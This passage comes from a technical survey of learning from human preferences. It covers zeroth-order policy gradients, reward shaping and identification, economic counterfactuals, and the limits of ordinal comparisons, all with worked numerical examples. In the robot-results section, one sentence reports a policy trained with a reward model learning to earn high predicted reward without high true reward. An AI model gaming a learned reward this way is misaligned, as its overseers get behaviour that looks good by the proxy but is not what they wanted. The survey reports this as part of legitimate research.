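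When the policy class does not contain the best policy, Kallus expects each learner to move toward its own best approximation. These approximations may differ, because a policy can fit preferences well and still earn less reward than another policy in the class.

### When chance breaks the formula

Kallus's learners still rely on the formula for the best penalised policy. The formula works for single responses. DPO's version for sequences also works when an action fully determines the next state, as when a language model adds a word to a text, but it fails when the next state depends on chance.

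Suppose a bet wins 3 or loses 2 with equal probability, and declining it brings 0. The bet is worth 0.5 on average. People who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer winning 3 to declining 95.3% of the time, and losing 2 to declining 11.9% of the time, so betting is preferred to declining in 53.6% of comparisons overall. DPO treats both outcomes as the same action, so it fits this overall rate and estimates that betting is better by only 0.14. Getting the correct answer of 0.5 requires converting each rate into a reward gap, 3 and −2, before averaging.

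Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, build a method on this order of operations. "Zeroth-order" means that the method learns how to improve a policy by comparing values at different settings, without computing derivatives. A policy with d adjustable parameters improves through repeated rounds of five steps:

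1. Choose a random direction v and move the parameters a short distance μ along it to get a slightly different policy.
2. Run the current policy and the changed policy N times each, and pair up the resulting *trajectories*, the full records of what happened.
3. Show each pair to M people and record the share who prefer the changed policy's trajectory.
4. Turn each share into a reward gap with the inverse of the link, and average the N gaps.
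5. Move the parameters along v if the average is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the average.

Suppose that for three pairs, 60%, 45% and 55% of people prefer the changed policy's trajectory. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gaps are 0.41, −0.20 and 0.20. Their average, 0.135, estimates the difference in value between the two policies. The update multiplies this estimate by d/μ and a learning rate α. With d = 10 parameters, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the parameters move 0.135 along v.

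The method estimates the difference in value between two nearby policies instead of learning a reward function. This estimate only has to be accurate for the current policy update, whereas a reward model has to score any behaviour the policy may adopt later. The method also doesn't require a trajectory's total reward to be the sum of rewards for individual steps. A developer who wants to penalize moving away from a reference policy can compute the penalty from the action probabilities and subtract it without human feedback.

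Even without a closed formula, the method assumes that the link is known and that the value changes smoothly with the parameters. It also needs a panel of people for every pair, because one person's answer gives a share of 0 or 1, which corresponds to an infinite gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ying trim extreme shares, but small panels still give biased gaps, and averaging over more trajectories doesn't remove the bias. A very small μ makes the bias worse, because the update divides the error by μ.

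### The cost in human judgements

The guarantee concerns the *gradient*, the direction in which the value rises fastest, whose length gives the steepness of the rise. After T updates, the expected squared length of the gradient, at a policy picked at random from those visited, is at most of the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N,

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. The terms come from the limited number of updates, the limited number of judges per pair and the limited number of trajectories. To bring the squared length down to ε, the method needs at most on the order of

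(d⁸H³/ε⁵) log(d/ε)

human judgements. Doubling the number of parameters raises this bound more than 256 times. A small gradient also means only that no small change to the parameters would improve the policy much. A very different policy might still be better.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on a simulated five-by-five grid with random rewards, where each action had a 40% chance of being reversed. The policy had 100 parameters, so d⁸ alone is 10¹⁶. The experiment used far fewer judgements than that, but still a million per update, with 1,000 simulated judges comparing each of 1,000 pairs of trajectories.

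The final policy earned 1.94 on average, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO and 1.71 for a version of DPO that kept collecting new comparisons. Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so the advantage over the reward model is small. Ordinary DPO earned −4.13. Zhang and Ying suggest that it scored so low partly because its formula is wrong here and partly because it had to stay near a poor reference policy.

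In a variant with a different link, the new method earned 2.13, the reward model 1.72 and the updated DPO 1.69. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it used the correct link, while the others assumed a logistic one. With at most 200 judges per pair, it still earned 2.02, although its performance fluctuated more during training.

### Keeping only the direction

If the true link is twice as steep as the zeroth-order method assumes, the method overestimates every gap by a factor of two, so its steps are twice as long but still go in the right direction. If the assumed link has the wrong shape, the direction can be reversed. Suppose the judges favour one position or the other by 1.5, as before, and the changed policy is behind by 1 in four pairs and ahead by 3 in a fifth, which makes it worse by 0.2 on average. The logistic formula turns the judges' preference rates into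 gaps of about −0.24 in the four pairs and 6.69 in the fifth, so the changed policy seems better by 1.15 on average.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) therefore does not estimate the size of the difference. It also compares the current policy with a slightly changed one, but it shows each judge two batches of D trajectories and asks which batch is better on average. It takes the majority of N such votes, then moves the parameters along v if the changed policy wins and in the opposite direction if it loses. The learning rate sets the step length in advance, so the method doesn't need a link to determine it.

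This works because, for a small change μv, the difference in value is approximately μ times the dot product of v and the gradient. If the changed policy is better, v points at least partly uphill, and otherwise −v does. A single step may point well away from the gradient, but the average step points along it.

The method replaces the known link with weaker conditions on its shape. The link must be smooth and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero, and people must be as likely to prefer a batch that is ahead by some amount as to reject one that is behind by the same amount. The method also assumes that people judge batches by their average reward. Batches are necessary because a policy with a higher average reward can lose most comparisons of single trajectories. In the example with five pairs, the worse policy would receive 55% of the votes.

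Larger batches reduce this problem. The smallest difference in value that the votes can reliably reveal is at most on the order of H/√D, ignoring logarithms, so quadrupling the number of trajectories per batch halves this bound. More votes cannot make up for batches that are too small, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be poor at averaging over large ones.

Close decisions can also take very many votes. If the batches in the example are large enough for the averages to settle, the better policy leads by 0.2. These judges are so insensitive to small gaps that it would receive only 50.2% of the votes, and confirming its lead would take about 200,000 of them. The guarantee reflects this through the link's slope at zero, σ′(0). With a suitable μ, the expected length of the gradient is at most of the order of

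√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

ignoring logarithms, where ε_D is the smallest difference that batches of size D can reliably reveal. To bring the length down to g when the slope is fixed, it is enough to have about d³H/g⁶ votes, but each vote may require a judge to compare two batches of about d²H²/g⁴ trajectories. Like the earlier bound, this is a worst case, and it does not promise the best policy overall.

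### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They used much less feedback than the theory requires, only a single pair of trajectories between updates. All the methods started from the same policy, trained on expert demonstrations. The simulated judges followed either a logistic link or a linear one, under which the preference probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The reward model, the updated DPO and the earlier zeroth-order method assumed a logistic link in both cases. The evolution strategy repeatedly made random changes to the policy and kept whichever version the judge preferred. The table gives average total rewards over 50 runs.

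| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| DPO with new comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Knowing the link gave the earlier method a small advantage when the link was right. With the linear link, the earlier method's reward fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying explain that a wrong link mostly distorts the length of the earlier method's steps, so it still learns but less steadily. But the link may not fully explain the difference. If each pair received only one vote, trimming would leave the earlier method with two possible estimates,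 equal in size and opposite in sign, so it would use only the direction, as Sign-SZPO does.

Training with the reward model produced a worse policy than the starting one, because the policy learned to earn a high predicted reward without earning a high true reward. Christiano and colleagues had trained simulated robots with a reward model in 2017, so the set-up probably contributed to this failure. The robots' movements are mostly predictable, which helps explain why one pair per update was enough for the zeroth-order methods.

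### What each method assumes instead

Each method replaces the reward with something narrower, and the assumptions differ accordingly.

| Method | What it estimates instead of a reward | Assumption it drops | What it needs in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiparametric preference optimisation | The policy's log-ratios, up to a positive factor and a constant for each prompt | A known link | One increasing curve for all comparisons, a policy class that contains the best policy, varied responses and a fixed divergence limit |
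| Zeroth-order policy gradient | The difference in value between two nearby policies | A formula connecting the best policy to the reward | A known link, a panel of judges for each pair and a value that changes smoothly with the parameters |
| Sign-SZPO | Which of two nearby policies has the higher value | Both the known link and the formula | A symmetric, increasing link, judges who can compare the averages of batches, and the same smoothness |

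The methods also differ in how often they need new human judgements. Kallus's learners can work from a fixed collection of comparisons, and changing the divergence limit later requires no new ones. The zeroth-order methods need new judgements for every update, because each judgement concerns two policies that the next update replaces. Zhang and Ying suggest reusing judgements from earlier rounds or replacing people with an AI judge. An AI judge would save human time, but the policy would learn the AI's preferences, and people would have to check separately that these match their own.

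## Changed environments and other targets that require the reward

People's choices determine differences in value only for the environment where they made those choices. The earlier example with L and R shows the problem with using these differences in another environment. L gives a reward of 0 and leads to x, which has a value of 4, while R gives a reward of 1 and leads to y, which has a value of 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, L was better by 1, and the pseudo-reward correctly gave this difference.

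Now let L lead to y and R lead to x. L is worth 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 and R is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so R is better by 3. The pseudo-reward is still −0.313 for L, −1.313 for R and 0 in both later states, so it favours L by 1.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar error. If L leads to x again but the discount factor falls to 0.2, L is worth 0.8 and R is worth 1. R is better by 0.2, but under the pseudo-reward L is again better by 1.

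### Why shaping stops cancelling

The pseudo-reward is the true reward after shaping with some potential c. The potentials that shaping adds and subtracts are sure to cancel only under the transition law and discount factor that produced the choices. Under a new transition law and a new discount factor γ̃, the value of a policy from state s₀ becomes

V′(π) = V(π) + c(s₀) + E[Σ γ̃ᵗ (γ̃ c(sₜ₊₁) − γ c̄(sₜ, aₜ))],

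where c̄(s, a) is the average potential of the next state under the old transition law. In the old environment, every term of the sum averages zero. In a new one, the sum can differ between policies.

In the example, x has a potential of −4 and y has a potential of 0. After the swap, the sum is 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × (−4) = 2 for L and 0.5 × (−4) − 0.5 × 0 = −2 for R. The pseudo-reward therefore raises L by 4 relative to R, which moves L from 3 below R to 1 above it.

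Other compatible rewards give other answers. Let d be the amount by which x pays more than y. Any reward that explains the original choices must put L ahead by 1, so L's immediate reward must exceed R's by 1 − 0.5d. After the swap, L's advantage is

(1 − 0.5d) − 0.5d = 1 − d.

With a discount factor of 0.2 and the original transitions, the advantage is 1 − 0.3d. The true d is 4, so the advantage is −3 after the swap and −0.2 with the discount factor of 0.2. But the person has only one option in each of x and y, so their choices contain no information about d, and the advantage after the swap could be any number.

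*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lists two uses among the targets that need the reward itself: computing values under new transition laws or discount factors, and interpreting the reward's features, such as whether the person likes being in state x. Absolute values also require the reward, because shaping shifts them even when the environment stays the same.

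### Which predictions survive

Economists often want to predict what people will do once they have adjusted to a change, rather than value a fixed policy. They call such predictions *counterfactuals*. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which counterfactuals are the same under every compatible reward. For several changes to the example, the table compares the true probability of choosing L with the one predicted from the pseudo-reward.

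| Change | True reward | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the reward for R | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Double every reward | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Double the reward in x only | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| Swap where L and R lead | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| Lower the discount factor to 0.2 | 45.0% | 73.1% |

The first two predictions are right because they depend only on L's original advantage of 1. Predicting the effect of doubling the reward in x requires knowing that reward, which is actually 4 but is 0 in the pseudo-reward.

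Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues prove that, among changes that are linear in the rewards, only three kinds are safe under every transition law: adding amounts fixed in advance, multiplying all rewards by the same number, and adding a common amount to every reward. Removing an option is also safe, as in the example with two restaurants. Adding an option is safe if its reward and transitions are a suitable mixture of those of existing options, such as tossing a coin to choose between L and R.

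Other changes are safe only under special transition laws. To find out whether a new transition law is safe, one picks a reference action J and computes, for every other action a,

A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and F_a contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. This matrix converts an assumed reward for J into the reward that a must have to explain the choices. Predictions are the same under every compatible reward exactly when A_a is the same before and after the change. The same test works for a new discount factor. An analyst can run it without estimating a reward, because it uses only the transition laws and the discount factors.

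When actions do not affect the next state, A_a is always the identity matrix, so changing the transition law is safe as long as actions still have no effect on the next state. Some other changes are still unsafe, such as multiplying the rewards of different actions by different numbers.

A reward that predicts behaviour correctly can also mismeasure how much people gain. Doubling every reward in the example raises the soft value of the starting state from 2.31 to 4.13. Doubling the pseudo-reward lowers it from 0 to −0.50, although both rewards predict the same choices. A subsidy of a fixed amount is safer, because every compatible reward gives the same new behaviour and the same gain.

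### Firms and farms

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues give a numerical example of a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost while it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Demand may be high, medium or low, and the analyst knows the firm's profit before fixed costs at each level. Data on entry costs and scrap values are very rare, so analysts usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The table compares the true model with the two models that result.

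| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with 0.9 off the entry cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| The same, with every demand level equally likely next period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

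The three models fit the firm's behaviour equally well because they differ only by shaping. Setting the scrap value to zero gives the firm a potential of −10 whenever it begins a period active. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reward for entering rises by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the entry cost falls from 9 to −0.5. The firm is now paid 0.5 to enter, and a 10% cut in the entry cost reduces that payment, as a tax would.

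The last row shows that some changes to the environment are harmless. The models' potentials depend only on whether the firm is active, and the new demand pattern does not affect how the firm becomes active or inactive, so shaping still cancels. This assumes that entry costs, fixed costs and scrap values do not vary with demand.

The same problem appears in the paper's study of real US farmland, where farmers decide each year whether to plant crops. The study uses data from 515 counties for 2010 to 2013 and from 132 of them for 2008 to 2013. One model assumed that leaving land out of crops has no switching costs, while the other used land prices to estimate these costs. In the first model, the estimated cost of planting was $722 an acre after a year of crops and $2,584 after a year without them. In the second, the estimates were $1,229 and $1,119, so planting no longer cost more after a fallow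 year. These estimates are imprecise, but a statistical test rejected the assumption of zero switching costs.

Both models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, with an elasticity of 0.57. Their predictions differed for a change designed to resemble a fertiliser tax, whose size depended on the estimated benefit of leaving a field fallow. The first model predicted that cropland would grow by 32%, and the second predicted that it would shrink. The first model did not capture the benefit of a fallow year, so the intended tax acted as a subsidy in that model.

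### Recovering the reward with a normalisation

If a target requires the reward, the analyst has to add information that the choices lack. The example has four unknown rewards, for L, R, x and y, but the choices give only one equation, that L is ahead by 1. Three numbers are missing, one for each state. In general, each state is missing one number, because its choice probabilities sum to 1 and so give one equation fewer than there are actions.

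A normalisation supplies these numbers by fixing the average immediate reward g(s) of a reference policy μ in each state s. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, called GenPQR, then recovers the reward in three steps:

1. Estimate the pseudo-reward, log π(a|s).
2. Solve Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[μQ(s′)], where μQ(s) is the average of Q in state s when μ chooses the action.
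3. Compute r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − μQ(s) + g(s).

Substituting the second equation into the third gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − μQ(s) + γ E[μQ(s′)],

which is the pseudo-reward after shaping with the potential −μQ, so the result is compatible with the choices. Averaging the third equation over μ gives g(s), so the result also satisfies the normalisation. No other compatible reward does.

Suppose an analyst knows that R pays 1, x pays 4 and y pays 0, and uses the policy that always chooses R as the reference. Then Q is 0 − 4 = −4 in x and 0 in y. For the first step,

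Q(L) = −0.313 − 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −3.313,

Q(R) = −1.313 − 1 + 0.5 × 0 = −2.313.

The reward for L is therefore −3.313 + 2.313 + 1 = 0, which is correct. The analyst can now work out that R will be better by 3 after the swap.

If the analyst wrongly assumes that x has reward 0, Q is 0 in x and −1.313 for L, and the inferred reward for L is 2. This reward explains the original choices perfectly. After the swap, it gives L a value of 2 and R a value of 1, the same error as with the pseudo-reward. An arbitrary normalisation therefore doesn't prevent the error, although the result looks like a recovered reward.

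An earlier method, DeepPQR, requires a single reference action whose reward is known and which people choose fairly often. GenPQR can also let the reference action vary from state to state, or fix the average reward of several actions instead. In the GenPQR paper's experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

A normalisation can also come from data. If hospital records contain patients' outcomes under standard care but not the treatment each patient received, the analyst can use standard care as the reference policy and the average outcome for each kind of patient as g. The analyst can then use the choice records to estimate how much better or worse each treatment is than that average. The outcomes must be in the same units as the reward, whose scale depends on how noisy the analyst assumes the physicians' choices are.

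### Choices in several environments

Another way to recover the reward is to watch people with the same reward act under different conditions. In the example, someone with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses L 73.1% of the time, and someone with a discount factor of 0.2 chooses it 45.0% of the time. If ρ is the immediate reward for L minus that for R, the softmax rule gives two equations:

ρ + 0.5d = 1 and ρ + 0.2d = −0.2.

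Subtracting one from the other gives 0.3d = 1.2, so d is 4 and ρ is −1. The analyst can now predict the effect of the swap without any normalisation. The levels of the rewards are still unknown, because adding one constant to the rewards for L and R and another to those for x and y would not change anyone's choices. The levels would matter if, for example, L began to end the process at once, because the analyst would then need to know the reward for y itself, not only how it compares with the reward for x.

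Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for soft-optimal people. If two people share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or transition laws, their choices usually determine the reward up to a constant. Shaping explains the exceptions, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out. Each environment has its own family of rewards compatible with the observed choices. Some ambiguity remains if a potential in the first environment and another in the second make the same non-constant change to the reward.

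This is unusual because the two families must agree on every action in every state, which gives one equation per action in each state, but each state has only two unknown potentials. With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknowns. The extra equations help only if the actions differ enough in where they lead.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) also considers three environments, and people who differ only in their discount factors. When only the discount factors differ, people's choices determine the reward up to a constant, unless some quantity that varies between states has the same expected next value whatever a person does. For example, people cannot affect the weather, so if they are happier on sunny days, we cannot learn this from their choices, however much they differ in patience.

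A learner who can design the environments may require only a few to recover the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm that approximately recovers a reward over d states, assuming the learner can observe the person's behaviour in any environment. The number of environments required grows only as log(d/ε), where ε is the allowed error. The paper also proposes a greedy method for learners who have fewer environments to choose from and see only a few demonstrations in each.

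With limited data, the environments must also differ enough. With 100 choices under each of the discount factors 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate of d has a standard error of about 1. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.45, the standard error would be about 6, larger than d itself. The method also requires that the people share a reward and are equally noisy, and that the analyst knows both discount factors. If two groups behave differently because they want different things, the calculation will still return a reward, but it will be wrong for both groups.

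### Preferences and mistakes

People who train a machine on human feedback often hope it will outperform the people who gave the feedback. Random errors in the feedback are not a major obstacle, because the softmax rule allows for them. Systematic errors are harder to handle, because an analyst who doesn't know about them will mistake them for preferences.

Suppose the person in the original example would, on reflection, count the next step at half its value, but counts it at only a fifth when choosing. They choose L 45.0% of the time and regret it when they choose R. An analyst who takes these choices at face value concludes that R is better by 0.2, although by the person's own considered standard L is better by 1. Imitation repeats the mistake as often as the person makes it, and choosing the best action under the pseudo-reward is worse because it always selects R.

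Knowing about the impatience is still not enough to correct for it. The analyst has to use choices made under a discount factor of 0.2 to work out what the person would gain under one of 0.5, and this requires knowing how much greater the reward is for x than for y. Correcting a known mistake can therefore require the reward even when the environment stays the same.

When the mistake is unknown, there are too many explanations. All of the following predict that someone will choose L 73.1% of the time:

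- L is better by 1, and the person chooses with the usual noise.
- R is better by 1, and the person tends to choose the worse option.
- The two are equally good, and the person has a habit of choosing L.

The best policy is to choose L under the first explanation and R under the second, while under the third the choice does not matter. Observing the person in more environments would not rule out the second explanation, because someone with the opposite rewards who always aims for the worst outcome would behave identically everywhere.

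In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied methods that infer both a person's reward and their way of choosing from behaviour alone. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility theorems. Even a learner that favours the simplest combination of reward and way of choosing always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but fail to separate what the person wants from how they go wrong. Separating them requires an assumption about people that does not come from watching them choose.

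Researchers have tried to supply better assumptions. Skalse and Abate mention models of people who dislike or seek risk, and of people who discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about the near future. They also cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models led to smaller ones. An attempt to learn the model of behaviour from data in a separate step ran into serious practical difficulties. Being wrong about which options people had can also be disastrous, because someone who never chooses L may dislike it or may not know it exists.

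Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely correct, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so they ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to false conclusions about the reward. Errors in the model matter much more when the aim is to find out what someone wants than when it is only to imitate them. For imitation, the inferred reward does not have to match the person's real intentions as long as it helps to reproduce their behaviour.

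None of this makes it better in general to fit a reward first. If the assumptions about people's mistakes are wrong, the fitted reward model contains those mistakes, and so does a policy fitted directly. An explicit reward helps with a systematic mistake only when someone has independent evidence of what the mistake is.

### Bounds and worst-case choices

An analyst who has neither a trustworthy normalisation nor data from several environments can often still draw conclusions that hold for every reward compatible with the observed choices. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) replace strong assumptions, such as a scrap value of zero, with mild ones, such as positive entry and fixed costs. They then compute the lowest and highest values of the target, such as the average gain from a subsidy, across all rewards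 that fit the choices and satisfy these assumptions.

In the earlier example of the firm, suppose the analyst knows only that the entry cost and the fixed cost are not negative, and that these costs and the scrap value do not vary with demand. The entry cost can then be anything from 0 to 113.5, so a 10% cut is worth between 0 and 11.35 each time the firm enters. This range is wide compared with the true figure of 0.9, but it rules out the model with a scrap value of zero, which predicted that the subsidy would discourage entry.

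Kalouptsidi and colleagues also revisit a 2007 study of three kinds of export subsidy, which found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if scrap values are the same in every state. If they can vary, subsidies for starting to export might be best.

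Bounds describe what is unknown but do not say what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Let 𝓡 be the set of compatible rewards, and let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Their rule picks the x that achieves

min over x of max over r in 𝓡 of L(r, x).

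The resulting number is the worst-case loss that the analyst must be prepared to accept. Lazzati and Metelli call it the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. Skalse and colleagues' test only establishes whether the feedback is sufficient, while this number also measures how much the analyst could lose when it is not.

In the swap example, suppose the analyst knows only that the reward for x exceeds the reward for y by some d between 0 and 5. L's advantage over R, 1 − d, is then between −4 and 1. Always choosing L, which maximizes the pseudo-reward, could lose 4, while always choosing R could lose at most 1. A policy that chooses L with probability q loses 4q on average if d is 5 and 1 − q if d is 0. These losses are equal when q is 0.2, so the policy with the smallest worst-case loss chooses L a fifth of the time and loses at most 0.8 on average.

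If the analyst learned that the reward for x is at least 1 higher than for y, R would be at least as good as L under every remaining reward function, so always choosing R would risk no loss. R's advantage over L could still be anywhere from 0 to 4. The same rule would estimate it at the midpoint, 2, which could be off by as much as 2.

The approach needs a limit on the possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli assume every reward lies between 0 and 1. With no limit on d, either choice in the example could lose any amount, and no policy would be safe. The rule also gives full weight to the worst compatible reward, however implausible it is. Someone with good reason to think d was close to 4 would always choose R instead of mixing. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume the analyst has no probabilities for the different rewards.

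Maximising over all compatible rewards can be difficult. Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm, with guarantees, for estimating how much better one policy is than another, and they test it in a small illustrative experiment. If the worst-case loss is still too large, they advise collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

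## Trade-offs that need the strength of a preference

Knowing which response people prefer is enough if a model can give every prompt its own best response. Comparisons without errors reveal the best response to each prompt, and a policy that always gives it collects the highest possible reward, whether that response is better than the others by 0.01 or by 100.

How strongly one response is preferred to another matters when improving the response to one prompt makes the response to another prompt worse. This can happen when a model can't distinguish two prompts or has too little capacity to treat them differently. A limit on the average divergence from a reference policy also forces trade-offs between prompts.

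### Three prompts and one strategy

Suppose a model must use the same strategy, A, B or C, for three prompts. People rank A over C over B on the first two prompts, and B over C over A on the third. A and B earn a reward of 1 where they come first and 0 where they come last. C earns either 0.9 on every prompt or 0.1 on every prompt.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
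| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if it earns 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C, if it earns 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

C is the best strategy in one case and the worst in the other. People's rankings are the same in both, so we can't tell the two cases apart from error-free comparisons, however many we collect.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) uses a similar example to show how the two-stage method goes wrong. If people compare every pair equally often and the model treats all prompts alike, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards follow the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option it beats on each ballot. Each prompt acts as a ballot, so A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. The method therefore chooses A regardless of how much reward C earns. If C earns 0.9, choosing A loses about a quarter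 of the available reward.

Mixing strategies can limit the loss. Suppose a developer knows everything about the example except C's reward, which is between 0 and 1. Using A three quarters of the time and C the rest always earns at least three quarters of the best possible total. Mixing works much less well when there are many strategies.

### Two impossibility results

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always find the best available model from error-free comparisons alone. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and the other writes the better poem. Two developers agree on which answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm must choose the same model for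 both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

The proof depends on which models are available. If a third model gave the better answer and wrote the better poem, both developers would want it, and comparisons would be enough to find it.

Whitfill and Slocum also show that if preferences between models satisfy four standard conditions from decision theory, one can represent them by adding up a model's average reward on each prompt. As in Skalse and Abate's result, ranking all models then determines the rewards except for a constant for each prompt and one positive multiplier shared by all prompts. Error-free comparisons determine much less, since they would not change if the rewards for the medical question were 100 times larger and the rewards for the poem stayed the same.

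To see whether such trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Overfitting or mistaken labels could also have raised some of these losses, so we can't infer from this result how often a trade-off was unavoidable.

Zhao and colleagues show how large the loss can be. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of m strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each prompt. Labellers compare the results of every pair of strategies on every prompt, without errors. They prove that for every pretrained model and every training algorithm, there is some reward function for which the best obtainable model earns at least on the order of √m times as much reward as the trained one. This holds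 when there are far more prompts than strategies or internal states, so the model can't treat every prompt individually.

An example in which the same strategy must be used for every prompt shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of prompts, and each group ranks a different strategy first. In one group, the important one, the top strategy earns 1 and the rest earn almost nothing. In the other nine, every strategy earns about 0.01, with differences just large enough to produce the rankings. The important group's top strategy earns 0.109 on average across all prompts. The rankings do not show which group is important, so the safest choice is to pick one of the ten top strategies at random, which earns 0.019 on average. The best strategy earns 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, it would earn about 51 times as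 much.

The problem remains even though real models can respond differently to different prompts. Zhao and colleagues show that one can still divide the prompts into groups that the model must treat similarly. Their worst-case result establishes that a harmful reward function exists for every model, but not that people's actual rewards resemble it.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when models learn to reason. *Backtracking*, or returning to earlier steps to check and correct them, makes an answer longer but sometimes prevents a mistake. It therefore resembles C when C earns 0.9, which is slightly worse on easy prompts and much better on hard ones. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that used backtracking with a correct answer that did not. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases.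 This supports only part of their explanation, because the judge was an AI and the test left out questions that a model answers correctly only if it backtracks.

### Inferring strength from noisy choices

Both results so far assume that people never make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes choose the worse option, and how often they do so shows how large the gap in reward is. In the three-prompt example, if C earns 0.9, people prefer A to C 52.5% of the time on the first two prompts, and C to A 71.1% of the time on the third. If C earns 0.1, the two percentages swap. Enough comparisons would therefore show which strategy is best.

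This calculation gets the strength of a preference from an assumption about the noise. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, one that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would give the two improvements similar rewards. Even if the model were right, large gaps in reward would be hard to measure, because people would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons for a gap of 10 and about once in 485 million for a gap of 20.

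If people notice spelling mistakes more reliably than medical ones, the link would differ between prompts, so learning it from the data, as Kallus does, would not help.

Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, and a single comparison can't show how often people would prefer the same response. A reward model can still estimate the strength of a preference by pooling comparisons of similar responses, just as a pollster can estimate a town's opinion by asking each resident once. But this estimate depends on which comparisons the model treats as similar.

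Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem with noisy choices. They use a form of the Bradley-Terry model in which people choose option i over option j with probability

u(i) / (u(i) + u(j)),

where u is the positive reward that the developer wants to maximise on average. Only the ratio of the two rewards matters here. People who compare rewards of 1 and 0.5 choose the better option 67% of the time, and so do people who compare 0.1 and 0.05. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0.5 on one prompt, while A earns 0.05 and B earns 0.1 on another. A is the better strategy for the two prompts together, but the same choice rates would result if the first prompt mattered little and the second a great deal, which would make B better.

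In this version, the worst-case loss factor grows in proportion to the number of strategies rather than its square root. The theorem does not cover the logistic form used elsewhere, in which the probability depends on the difference between the rewards. However, the two forms describe the same choices if the logistic form's reward is the logarithm of u. A developer cannot tell from choice data whether to average u or its logarithm, and the answer can change which policy comes out best.

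### When people disagree

The same problem arises with a single prompt if people want different things. Replacing the three prompts in the example with three people would leave the rankings and totals unchanged.

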